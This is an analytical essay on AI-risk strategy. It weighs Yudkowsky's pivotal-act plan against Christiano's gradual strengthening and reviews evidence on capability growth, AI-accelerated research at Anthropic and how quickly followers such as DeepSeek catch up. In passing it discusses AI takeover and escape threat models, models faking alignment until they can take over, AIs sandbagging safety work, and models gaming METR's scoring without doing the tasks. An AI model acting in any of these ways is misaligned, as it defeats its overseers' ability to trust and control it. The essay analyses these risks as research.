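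Karnofsky elaborated on the condition with an imaginary company called Magma, which is between six months and two years ahead of its competitors. Magma makes its AI safe, uses it to defend the world and to align stronger AIs, and tries to stay ahead. He saw several ways for this to fail. Safety methods might stop working on stronger systems, or careless developers might invest more and overtake Magma. Attacking might also be so much easier than defending that dangerous AIs could do catastrophic damage even if the safe ones had several times their resources. Byrnes, who doubted that good AIs could protect everyone, had a similar fear.

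If containment was failing, Karnofsky thought governments should suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. He could even imagine cases in which it was right, as a last resort, to use an AI that might be catastrophically misaligned to stop others from deploying something worse. That comes close to a pivotal act, but Karnofsky would try everything else first and would want governments to authorize the force, whereas Yudkowsky in 2022 expected everything else to fail.

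Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, so he has a personal stake in the idea that a careful company should stay near the front. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity remained reckless, though he thought people were handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He also strongly rejected the common belief that every developer would like to slow down and races only because the others do. This makes the races he hopes to avoid harder to prevent, because somebody must persuade or compel any developer that wants to go fast, whereas companies that all want to slow down need only a way to trust each other.

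### Defensive technology and the time to install it

Some later writers have kept Christiano's basic idea but said more about where AI labor should go. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023, usually read as defensive acceleration. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes it as developing beneficial technologies, especially those that are defensive, decentralized or democratic, faster than harmful ones. The proposal covers pandemics and authoritarian government as well as AI. It is probably the proposal here furthest from a pivotal act, because decentralized defenses would not require people to trust the leading company or state.

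Any such defense needs time. Society can adapt to a dangerous ability between when a leading model first gains it and when an open-weight model has it too. If a leading model learns to find serious software flaws in March and an open-weight model can do the same in December, software companies have to find and repair those flaws, and their customers have to install the repairs, within nine months.

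This adaptation time can be longer than the leader's lead, because the second company to reach a capability may guard it as carefully as the first. But the time is wasted if the leader keeps its model secret and tells nobody what it can do, because defenders then learn nothing until a less careful developer releases something similar. One remedy is to give defenders access first, as Anthropic has tried to do for software with Project Glasswing.

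Carlsmith focuses more narrowly than Buterin on how to use AI to deal with the danger from misaligned AI. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AIs speed up the research that makes AIs more capable. In the other, AIs that are safe to use help people learn to develop stronger AIs safely, judge the risks better and hold back when necessary, which lets people safely use more capable AIs. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AI speeds up only capability research, he expects disaster unless alignment proves fairly easy or people hold back for a long time.

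The best time for this work is what he calls the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but still cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He thinks people with a limited ability to pause AI development might do best to pause during this period, when each extra month allows far more useful work than it would have earlier. Better precautions could also extend the period. For example, strong computer security could make it safe to work with an AI that would otherwise be able to escape.

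Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists, or that it would last long. An AI in that range could also speed up capability research, and its developer would have a strong commercial incentive to use it that way. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* similarly worried that it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. Carlsmith also sees why people distrust anyone who plans to race to the brink and stop at the last second. Practicing restraint early might make it easier later.

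He also worries that people may be unable to get good safety work out of AIs or to recognize it when they see it, and that the AIs might deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks. Even so, he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labor without seriously trying to use it. He agrees with Christiano that the improvements could come from many people and AIs, none of whom does anything dramatic, and he suggests calling the result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

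### What gradual strengthening predicts

If Christiano's view is right, dangerous abilities should arrive in steps small enough for people to see them coming. AI should speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, and AIs should improve themselves through ordinary research and development, with no sudden threshold. AI should become truly useful to alignment researchers at about the same time as it does to the people making it more capable. Contrary to what *AGI Ruin* predicts, problems such as an AI pretending to be aligned should also appear while systems are too weak to do lasting harm, and researchers should be able to study and reduce them.

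We would also expect defenders to gain at least as much as attackers from each new model, and to install the improvements before careless groups obtain similar models. We would expect careful developers to stay at or near the front without giving up their precautions, and convincing demonstrations of danger to lead at least some companies and governments to change what they do, even if late and clumsily.

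Evidence for one of these expectations may be only weak evidence for the others. Even if AI progresses smoothly and alignment researchers learn a great deal from weak systems, hospitals could still fail to install software fixes and governments could still ignore the warnings. Christiano would then be right about how the technology develops, but the world would be no harder to overpower.

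## The points on which they part, and what would count as evidence

Someone choosing between a pivotal act and gradual strengthening has to answer six questions:

1. Does AI capability grow continuously, and slowly enough for defenses to keep up?
2. How long is the leader's lead?
3. When attackers and defenders have similar AI, can the defenders hold?
4. Does AI become useful for defense and alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use?
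5. Will careful developers restrain themselves and cooperate?
6. Will governments act in time and with force?

The table lists what each side expected on each crux in 2022, before MIRI shifted its focus from an AI-enabled act to a worldwide halt.

| Crux | Pivotal act | Gradual strengthening | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth | Sharp jumps, too fast for defenses | Steady growth with visible smaller steps, over years or possibly months | Whether dangerous abilities appear without weaker versions first |
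| 2. Lead | Short, with several followers within two years | Also short, with careless developers close behind | Almost nothing: **both expected fast followers** |
| 3. Defense | Attackers win, and one unaligned AI is enough | Defenders hold if they repair most weaknesses first | Whether early access to AI lets defenders stop attackers who later get similar AI |
| 4. Usefulness | An AI strong enough to matter is already dangerous | AI greatly speeds up safety work before it could take over | Whether safety researchers make large gains with AI that they can still control |
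| 5. Restraint | Careful developers fall behind or cut corners | Careful developers stay near the front and keep their precautions | What rivals do when a leader slows down for safety |
| 6. Governments | Too little, too late | Often late and clumsy, but still a better bet than one company seizing control | Binding limits that governments enforce against a powerful company or state |

Neither side should be surprised if a follower catches up in nine months, but they disagree about what has to happen in that time. They also differed over who would lead. Christiano recalls in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky had often expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

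Christiano and Yudkowsky also overlap in what they expected of governments. Christiano thought there was a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way" even if everyone agreed about the danger, so a feeble response is little evidence of which of them is right. Yudkowsky expected a forceful response less than Christiano did, so seeing one would be stronger evidence.

### Why the answers depend on each other

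The question about growth is both whether AI improves smoothly and whether it improves slowly enough for defenses to keep up. AI could improve a little every week and still go from harmless to lethal in a year, while hospitals needed two years to replace their software. Proof that progress is smooth would support Christiano's view of how AI develops, but it wouldn't show that his approach has time to work.

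*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why strategy depends on how fast AI improves. In a fast takeoff, a sudden rise to vastly superhuman AI, whoever has the first such AI controls what happens next and can do everything right without lobbying any government. If the takeoff is slower, people should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on learning to steer governments and companies. Yudkowsky replies that progress may look gradual in hindsight, when people know which measure to plot, without looking gradual to those living through it. A smooth curve is therefore better evidence if someone chose the measure beforehand.

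The speed of growth also determines how long a lead needs to be. A commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argued that the first developer with a human-level AI could copy it onto thousands of computers to form a whole company. If those copies learned to run themselves more efficiently, they might soon improve too fast for anyone to catch up. A lead of a few weeks would then be decisive, but if growth were slower, even six months might be too short to secure one country's hospitals.

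Whether defenders can hold is hard to judge from the number of successful attacks. Another remark in the same discussion was that an advantage for attackers may show up much more in what people don't build than in what gets destroyed. For example, a hospital that keeps its records offline because it cannot protect them may never suffer a breach, but it still loses the benefits of having them online.

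An advantage for attackers could make cooperation harder too. *Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's...* describes a recurring argument among people who work on security that if attacking usually beats defending, everyone does best by striking first, and cooperation collapses. The argument is too pessimistic where countries can detect an attack and retaliate, but it suggests that evidence that defense is weak should also make people less confident about restraint.

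One commenter on Critch's June essay doubted that a developer's initial attitude mattered much, because a developer with an aligned AGI could ask it whether acting alone was wise, and the AGI would correct the developer. But this assumes that the developer can recognize good advice, and it doesn't address rivals who began racing years earlier because they feared what the developer intended.

A single fact can change several answers at once. In the comments on his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that there was about a 15% chance of a "singularity", a point when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, by 2030. Another commenter told him that if he raised this to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress on alignment and fewer useful warnings. So if AI arrives sooner than expected, someone who treats these four changes as separate evidence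 against gradual strengthening may be counting one fact four times.

### Doom by default

Commenters on Critch's June essay tried to identify the cruxes. One suggested that assumptions about continuity were a crux. He thought Bensinger tended to expect abrupt change in general, including sudden jumps in how AI works and in what it can do, and a sudden rescue if one came.

Bensinger denied this. He thought that AGI is an invention, which at some point goes from not working to working, and that general intelligence is useful for nearly everything. If this makes AGI dangerous very suddenly, people will have to act quickly, and that conclusion doesn't require a wider theory of sudden change. I take his reply to mean that evidence about how AI itself develops should influence his view, but that the history of other technologies should have little effect on it.

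The same commenter's other crux was how likely doom is by default. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pivotal act has a 20% chance of saving everyone and otherwise ends in disaster. The act would quadruple humanity's chance of survival if that chance were otherwise 5%, but would cut it by two thirds if it were otherwise 60%.

Bensinger objected that a pivotal act is "a very specific key" for a very specific lock, not a desperate gamble. Even so, the need for one depends on how likely people are to survive without it. MIRI's governance team wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the default trajectory has "a high likelihood of catastrophe". The likelihood of survival without a pivotal act is not among the six questions because nobody can observe it directly. Any estimate has to come from the answers to those six, together with a guess about how hard alignment is.

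The two ended up doubting each other's approach about equally. Assuming the future is saved, Bensinger gave a 2–5% chance that pivotal processes would be how it happens, and the commenter gave about the same chance to acts that people plan as pivotal acts.

### How far an observation should move someone

An observation favors one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. The ratio between the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and it tells people how much to change their odds:

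odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if the first view is right ÷ probability if the second is right)

A follower catching up within a year may be alarming, but it barely helps to choose between the two views if it was about as likely on both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone considers the views equally likely, and that the event had a 90% chance on the pivotal-act view and an 80% chance on the gradual view. Once it happens, the probability of the pivotal-act view rises from 50% to only about 53%, since 90 ÷ (90 + 80) is roughly 0.53.

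Suppose a leading company pauses for safety and its main rivals pause too. If this had a 20% chance on the pivotal-act view and a 60% chance on the gradual view, someone who had thought the two views equally likely would lower the pivotal-act view from 50% to 25%. Someone who started by giving one of the views only 3% would need much more evidence. One observation that favored it three to one would raise it to about 8%, and three independent ones would raise it to only about 45%.

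Christiano and Yudkowsky made a real bet of this kind, which Christiano set out in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. At 16%, Yudkowsky considered a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did, so a win would move an observer who gave their views even odds to 67% in favor of Yudkowsky's. Without a win, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and the observer would move only about two percentage points toward his view.

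Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies announced gold-medal results in July 2025. OpenAI said its model used general-purpose techniques, and it tested the model under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access.

Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, from 30% to 50%. But he had also said that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. He thought it reasonable not to update much on the result, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.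 The two-to-one ratio is evidence about their forecasts and, more weakly, about their strategies.

Much of the surprise came before the medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that Google announced in May that its AI had solved a "medium-hard" problem from that year's US olympiad. The models' failure on the one "brutal" problem in July ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Anyone who had already taken the May result into account had little reason to change their mind in July.

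Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find even this bet. They looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely than his own did that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world did end.

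Still, people can say in advance what would change their minds. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra, an AI risk researcher, asks Narayanan, a computer scientist skeptical of many claims about AI risk, whether he would support a pause if an AI could get past certain identity checks. He could imagine supporting some version of one if a randomized trial gave compelling evidence that the AI could do this, and if open-weight models were far enough behind that a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Because that gap can change, the same trial result could justify a pause in some years but not others.

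### When evidence hurts both plans

If a follower matches the leader after three weeks, the leader has no time to carry out a pivotal act safely, and defenders have no time to repair much software. This outcome supports neither view, but comparing only the two can make it seem to support one of them, because their probabilities have to add up to 100%.

Adding a third possibility, that neither plan works, avoids this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives a 40% chance that only the pivotal act would work, a 40% chance that only gradual strengthening would, and a 20% chance that neither would. If the three-week follower was 20% likely in each of the first two cases and 80% likely in the third, then seeing it lowers the first two chances to 25% each and raises the third to 50%. Both plans now look much worse, though the evidence doesn't favor either over the other.

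Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for an alternative to both plans, a worldwide halt. The failure of both plans wouldn't make a halt feasible. Evidence that developers behind the leader can catch up quickly makes a halt more attractive, but it is less likely to happen if the evidence also shows that governments won't act.

### When evidence comes from AIs that cannot win

People have survived every AI tested so far, but those tests may reveal little about an AI that could overpower humanity. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that deliberately pretends to be aligned. If this problem appears about as early as a typical one, then about half the alignment problems of a superintelligence will first appear after that one. Others may return after an early fix suppressed them. Researchers can try to provoke problems early, but he thinks this helps only as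 far as they foresee the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on a much stronger AI.

Christiano answered that if researchers fail to solve this kind of deception, later problems hardly matter because everyone dies anyway, and if they solve it, they can then study the later problems. This is a good reply to the claim that early research is useless, but it doesn't show that researchers will find the later problems in time.

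Good news about weak systems may therefore count for less than bad news. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that Christiano gives a 95% chance, and Yudkowsky 85%, that researchers will fix a certain kind of deception in today's models. For a reader who starts out giving each view a 50% chance of being right, success would raise Christiano's to only about 53%, while failure would raise Yudkowsky's to 75%, because he gave failure a 15% chance and Christiano only 5%. The asymmetry holds whenever both sides expect the same success.

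One commenter on Christiano's reply expected dangerous AI to come from more brain-like systems that learn by planning and trial and error, not from large language models like those behind ChatGPT. He thought this approach might produce an AI that could destroy the world within a couple of years of becoming prominent, or immediately. If so, a decade of steady progress in language models would be poor evidence of a slow takeoff.

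How well today's evidence applies to stronger AI depends on what the evidence is about. If hospitals take months to install an urgent software repair, that should worry people about stronger AI too, because the same hospitals will have to install the next repair. The behavior of companies and governments is a less reliable guide, since a more frightening AI could make them either more cautious or more desperate. A model's good behavior while it has no chance of taking over is the least reliable, because a misaligned AI would have reason to behave well until it had that chance.

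## How fast and how smoothly capability has grown

Christiano expected AI to improve in steps small enough for people to see coming. Judging whether it does requires a general measure of what AI can do. Two such measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch index, both show fairly smooth growth that became much faster in 2024.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It averages the times of the successful attempts to get the task's length. It then runs an AI model on every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to one half.

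A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

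The people METR hires come to each task with no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can replace an experienced engineer for a day and a half.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year. But the old tasks had given doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so a modest change in the tasks shortened the estimates for the same periods by about a fifth.

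The measure is weakest on long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. On March 3, 2026, it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 first reported, and the corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days. It also reports that METR reviewed runs on these long tasks and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because the model had exploited the scoring without doing the work.

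On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, most of the tasks are shorter than the length at which it would fail half the time, so METR has to guess that length. The best-known evidence of smooth growth therefore became hard to interpret just before some of the most striking results on other tests.

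| Model | Release | 50% time horizon in minutes (range) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 142 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | no estimate | 162 |
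| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no estimate | 167 |

The first five horizons come from METR's January figures, before the correction. The ranges are too wide to tell from these numbers alone whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of GPT-5.

### Combining many tests into one score

Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of ability, but few models have been tested on all of its benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. It expects a model to score close to zero on a benchmark that is far too hard for it and close to 100% on one that is far too easy, with scores rising steeply in between. This lets it compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the older model failed everything on the newer tests.

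The scale of Epoch's index is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. A ten-point rise does not correspond to a 10% improvement in anything, and a steady rise in the index could accompany a steady, growing or shrinking effect on the world.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not "reason", meaning work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Epoch AI also found that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves of several shapes to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit.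 It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models.

This acceleration was fairly abrupt. Between June and December 2024, the record rose from 130 to almost 143, about as much as the older kind of model would have gained in two years. Growth was steadier after that. From the start of 2025 to August 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than about 3 points, which is less than three months' growth at the current rate.

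GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3, 2026, beat the record by more than that. Epoch gave it 167, about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5. But that was only about two points above the trend Epoch had fitted to data it collected two days before the release. The trend line was at 165 on the release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162 to 171.

### A sudden rise on one test

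Astra performed very differently on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

The last figure, 62.7%, comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one treats every company's models the same way, letting them carry forward only the notes they write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Both scores are for the same model in the same week, so only the 62.7% belongs in a comparison with March.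 Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning it used, and was 17.5% on the Standard harness at the "low" setting.

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". On Epoch's index, the same model falls close to a straight-line trend. Both can be right, because steady improvement in underlying skill can produce a sudden rise in success at tasks that take many steps.

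Suppose, with made-up numbers, that solving a game requires 20 correct inferences in a row. A model that gets each inference right 77% of the time will finish the game in about 0.5% of attempts. At 94% accuracy it will finish about 29% of the time, and at 98% about 67%. Between the first model and the last, accuracy rises by only about a quarter, but the completion rate rises more than a hundredfold. ARC Prize reported a similar "binary-like pattern" in leading models, which generally play a game about as efficiently as a person once they have understood it.

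Under Epoch's method, a model that suddenly does well on one benchmark gains some points, but its results on the other benchmarks limit how much its overall score can rise. Benchmarks become solvable at different times, so their separate jumps add up to a fairly smooth curve.

Which measure matters for the dispute depends on whether a dangerous ability is more like the average of many skills or more like one of the games. Breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and any of them can fail. An AI that succeeds once in 200 attempts may not worry its developers much, even if it is only one or two models away from succeeding most of the time. The 0.5% result in March was technically a weaker version of what came later, as Christiano would expect, but few people would have taken it as a warning.

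Before the launch, ARC Prize, which designed the test, expected that AI would need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. But six months later, with the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, however, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

### What the Olympiad bet adds

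Christiano had already lost his bet with Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad because of a similar surprise. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* includes Christiano's clarification that the AI had to exist before the contest. One commenter at first thought OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the terms, but Christiano later confirmed that he had lost.

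Christiano had also made a more confident forecast, which held up. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve an IMO's hardest problem, and in July 2025 the models failed on that problem. He considered this a better test of his view than the medal, because an AI can win gold by solving the easier problems in a lucky year. But Yudkowsky gave no probability for it, so the result is only weak evidence that Christiano's forecasts were better than his.

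One commenter thought the medal should raise an observer's odds on Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only about 1.05, not two. A factor of 1.05 would move someone from 50% to 51%.

The bet bears on how capability grows mainly because Christiano wrote beforehand that losing it would be significant evidence that the pace of AI depends more on social facts and engineering effort, and less on slow, smooth scaling. Ability in automated mathematics rose quickly once large companies took an interest, and the same could happen in any field that developers have neglected, including a dangerous one.

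### AI working on AI

Capability growth that has been smooth may not stay smooth if AI begins to do AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and Claude could lead a large share of the work without making the company faster. At that time, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

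In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. According to METR, a survey of staff provided little evidence because it was small and its questions were imprecise, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

By November, METR thought this had probably happened. It had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and it published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified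 tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by expanding its training compute faster. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

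Staff believed AI helped them far more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, the company would probably have sped up by much more than a factor of two, unless another part of the work held it back. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may also be too high.

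An estimate based on code volume is more modest. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that each line was as useful as before and that the code was no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

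Epoch's public scores provide a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose 17 points in the 15 months to September 2025 and 15.5 points in the next eight months, a clear acceleration. The acceleration looks smaller if the second period is extended to mid-August 2026, because no later Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 by then. The highest score from any developer accelerated much less. Anthropic was about 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and had taken the lead by June 2026, so some of its faster growth came from catching up.

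Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace changed only with a single step up at Mythos, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. METR had access to the unreleased models' scores, but outsiders cannot check them.

Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly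 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings. The estimate of a doubling at one company is therefore a serious one, made by a group that had earlier found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but others can't yet reproduce it.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On November 10, the company told investors that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says the company does not think that model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the documentation assesses only that model.

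METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic recognized the change about four months late, even though it was looking for it and had full access to its own data.

### Time to adapt

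The record since 2022 favors Christiano's view that AI improves continuously. As he predicted, general ability has grown without a leap from harmless to overwhelming, and AI has sped up research somewhat before it could speed it up enormously. Yudkowsky's point that progress may look gradual only in hindsight is weaker now, because METR introduced its measure in March 2025 and the models released later that year kept roughly to the trend. But Yudkowsky worried mainly about what happens once AI is strong enough to overpower people, and no AI measured so far is that strong. The evidence should moderately increase someone's confidence in Christiano's account of how AI develops.

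The evidence on whether growth leaves enough time is worse for gradual strengthening. Suppose a hospital network needs nine months to replace its vulnerable systems, a schedule that depends on budgets, suppliers and staff. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, AI will be able to do tasks more than four times as long by the time the work is finished, or more than eight times as long if it doubles every 89 days. If other developers follow Anthropic in doubling their pace, defenders will have about half as long to prepare for each new level of ability.

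Christiano allowed for growth this fast. Such growth also gives defenders better tools sooner, so the hospital might finish in less than nine months if AI does much of the work. These tools help people find and write repairs, but they help less with getting approval, testing equipment and persuading owners to install the repairs.

A sudden jump could still come later. METR (2026) sees a good argument that a truly general AI would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. To get there, the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted a steady exponential much better than such a curve. But there is little evidence about when the change would begin or how sharp it would be, and forecasts that include it depend heavily on a number nobody has measured.

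If better AI models speed up the work of building better models, each improvement can take less time than the last until something else limits progress. METR looked for limits in computing power, data and new algorithms, and found no significant evidence that any of them would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

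*METR Time Horizons*, however, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that progress since 2024 was unusually fast because companies were rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their spending, they can no longer expand it so quickly. By October 2026, METR had seen no such slowdown at Anthropic, but it was not confident about future growth. It had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

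## How quickly followers catch up

What a leader can do with its lead depends on how soon other developers catch up. The most famous follower is DeepSeek, whose R1 model caused such alarm in January 2025 that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17%.

### What V3 and R1 matched

DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which it released on December 26, 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored lower than both on tests of factual knowledge in English, higher than both on those in Chinese, and slightly lower than Claude on software engineering. The two American models had come out in May and June, so by its own comparison DeepSeek was six or seven months behind.

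R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December. R1 followed on January 20, 2025, four months after the preview and less than two months after the full version. DeepSeek's release list (2026) also includes an early version, R1-Lite, from November 20, 2024.

OpenAI let users see only o1's final answers, so DeepSeek had to find its own way to train such a model. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how it did so. They gave V3's base model questions with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, the program scored them, and training made the better answers more likely. Each answer's weight in training was

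weight = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success on a hard question gets a large weight. The method doesn't need human-written solutions or the second large model that an older technique required. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

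R1 was quick compared with earlier followers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model to match GPT-4. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that R1 did not fully catch up.

### What the training cost leaves out

V3's training cost surprised many people more than its abilities did. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the main stage took less than two months. The company estimated the cost at $5.576 million, based on a total of 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

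That figure is the cost of one successful training run. The V3 report says it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1.

The comparison with American companies was also misleading, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. Since V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models of a year earlier, he thought it should have been expected to cost about an eighth as much as they did. DeepSeek also reportedly owned 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American company had.

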